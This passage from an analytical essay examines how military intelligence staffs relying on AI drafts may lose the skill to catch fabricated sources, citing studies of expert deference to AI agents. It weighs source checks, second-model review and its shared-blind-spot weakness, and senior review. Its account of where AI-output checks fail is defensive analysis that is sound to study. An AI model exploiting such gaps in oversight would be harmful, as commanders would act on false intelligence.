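The closest substitute for military evidence comes from civilian professionals. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals with varying knowledge of data science thought aloud as they did the same hiring assessment with the same AI agent. Those who delegated more to the agent got further through the assessment, but their solutions were more often invalid. Experts tended to accept getting less done so that they could break the task into parts and check the agent's work. A headquarters that counts finished products would rate these experts as slower. The study links expertise to scrutiny, but the sample was small, and it didn't separate people who had learned with AI from those who had learned without it.

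Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) reports a larger trial of how far experts defer to AI, in which 50 professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026) explains that they evaluated an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and made five decisions, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent. Each decision had two reasonable options. The researchers secretly picked at random which one the agent would favour, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time.

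An agent with no influence would have matched the analysts' choices about half the time. If nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, 86% agreement means that the agent's preference settled about 72% of the decisions:

0.72 + (0.28 × ½) = 0.86

About half of the analysts surveyed later rated the final recommendation as more their own idea than the AI's.

Following the agent was never a mistake in this trial, so the results can't show how many fabrications these analysts would have missed. The trial is more relevant to the CIA's plan to have AI help draft key judgments. Many forecasts have two defensible versions, and an analyst could sign the one a model happened to produce while believing the choice was their own. Professional experience did little to keep these analysts from deferring to the agent, though it is unclear from the trial whether beginners would have deferred even more.

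### Checking the sources

The fourth claim behind the worry is that no other check makes up for what a reviewer doesn't know. The simplest other check is to compare every statement with the report it cites. This takes patience and access to the reports but little expertise, so it should work as well in twenty years as it does today. It should catch most invented reports, units and dates.

Checking sources is much weaker for conclusions. *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, draws a similar distinction between kinds of AI. If software labels a vehicle as an enemy tank, an operator can in principle check whether it was one, but language models used for intelligence analysis and planning pose a different challenge. No report contains the forecast of an attack within 48 hours, so staff have no source to check it against. The outdated manual shows another limit, since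 a genuine source may no longer be valid.

The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* suggests making conclusions easier to check by having AI tools keep a searchable log of the explanations an analyst considered and the doubts about each source, which finished documents usually leave out. A junior could learn a good deal from such a log, because it supplies the reasoning that makes a worked example useful. An automatic record of which reports the model opened is hard to dispute, but the model's own account of why it reached a conclusion is another AI draft. In the experiment with tutors, written reasoning made people accept wrong suggestions as well as right ones.

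### Adding a second model

A second model can do much of the source checking. Given drone report 22, it would find no mention of Kell Farm, even without knowing the battalion's habits. It could also flag that a report of six covered trucks doesn't identify their unit, which a lieutenant in a hurry might miss, and it can check all forty reports without tiring. A second model may well catch this kind of error better than the reviewer whose knowledge it replaces.

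Checking one model's draft with another helps less when both models are wrong in the same way. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat warn of "algorithmic monoculture", in which people who rely on the same models lose the variety of thinking that would let some of them notice what the models miss. If two models learned from old texts that a certain regiment rests after every march, neither will flag the claim. Ellis said that the CIA wants several AI suppliers so that no single company can constrain it, and the same policy would make shared errors somewhat less likely. A draft can also pass the tradecraft check, in which a model confirms that the draft states its confidence and cites its sources, and still be false.

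The second model may also change how people behave. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) describes Wharton research in which people using language models spent less and less time checking results, and relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong. A lieutenant who sees that another model has already approved a draft has even less reason to open a report. The article also describes Princeton research in which a chatbot's default replies made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. Canter's idea of using AI as a devil's advocate avoids some of this, because a list of objections gives the reviewer something to investigate.

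### Senior review, and how long it lasts

Senior officers are the check that staffs rely on now. To see how much they can make up for, take the two reviewers from the earlier signal detection example. Suppose that people who learned without AI catch 84% of fabrications, that people who learned from AI drafts catch 50%, and that a junior and then a senior read every draft. If their misses are unrelated:

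share that gets through = share the junior misses × share the senior misses

| Junior learned | Senior learned | Fabrications that get through, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | Without AI | 3 |
| From AI drafts | Without AI | 8 |
| From AI drafts | From AI drafts | 25 |

These percentages are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact figures. While the seniors are experienced, they make up for most of the juniors' weakness, and a commander might not notice any change. The larger increase comes when the juniors are promoted.

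The calculation also overstates how many fabrications the last pair would catch. Two people with the same training will tend to miss the same fabrications, and if they missed exactly the same ones, 50 would get through instead of 25. Adding a source check that exposes 80 of the 100 would leave 20 for the two reviewers to find. If those 20 were typical, about 5 would get through. But the 20 would probably resemble the six unidentified trucks, and reviewers who know little about the enemy might miss nearly all of them.

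A lieutenant who started in 2026 will probably be a captain correcting other people's drafts by about 2030, and could be running a division's intelligence section in the early 2040s. Review by senior officers may weaken sooner, because majors who no longer write summaries can lose some of their skill and smaller staffs would have fewer second readers. Canter recommends dedicated quality-assurance staff to check that an AI tool's changes make sense in context. A few specialists who still write from raw reports could do that for many sections, but somebody has to train their successors, and the accounting firm lost much of its knowledge when one such person left.

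The same dates limit the missing experiment, which needs a comparison group of lieutenants learning without AI. Each new intake will contain fewer of them unless a school or unit deliberately trains some without it.
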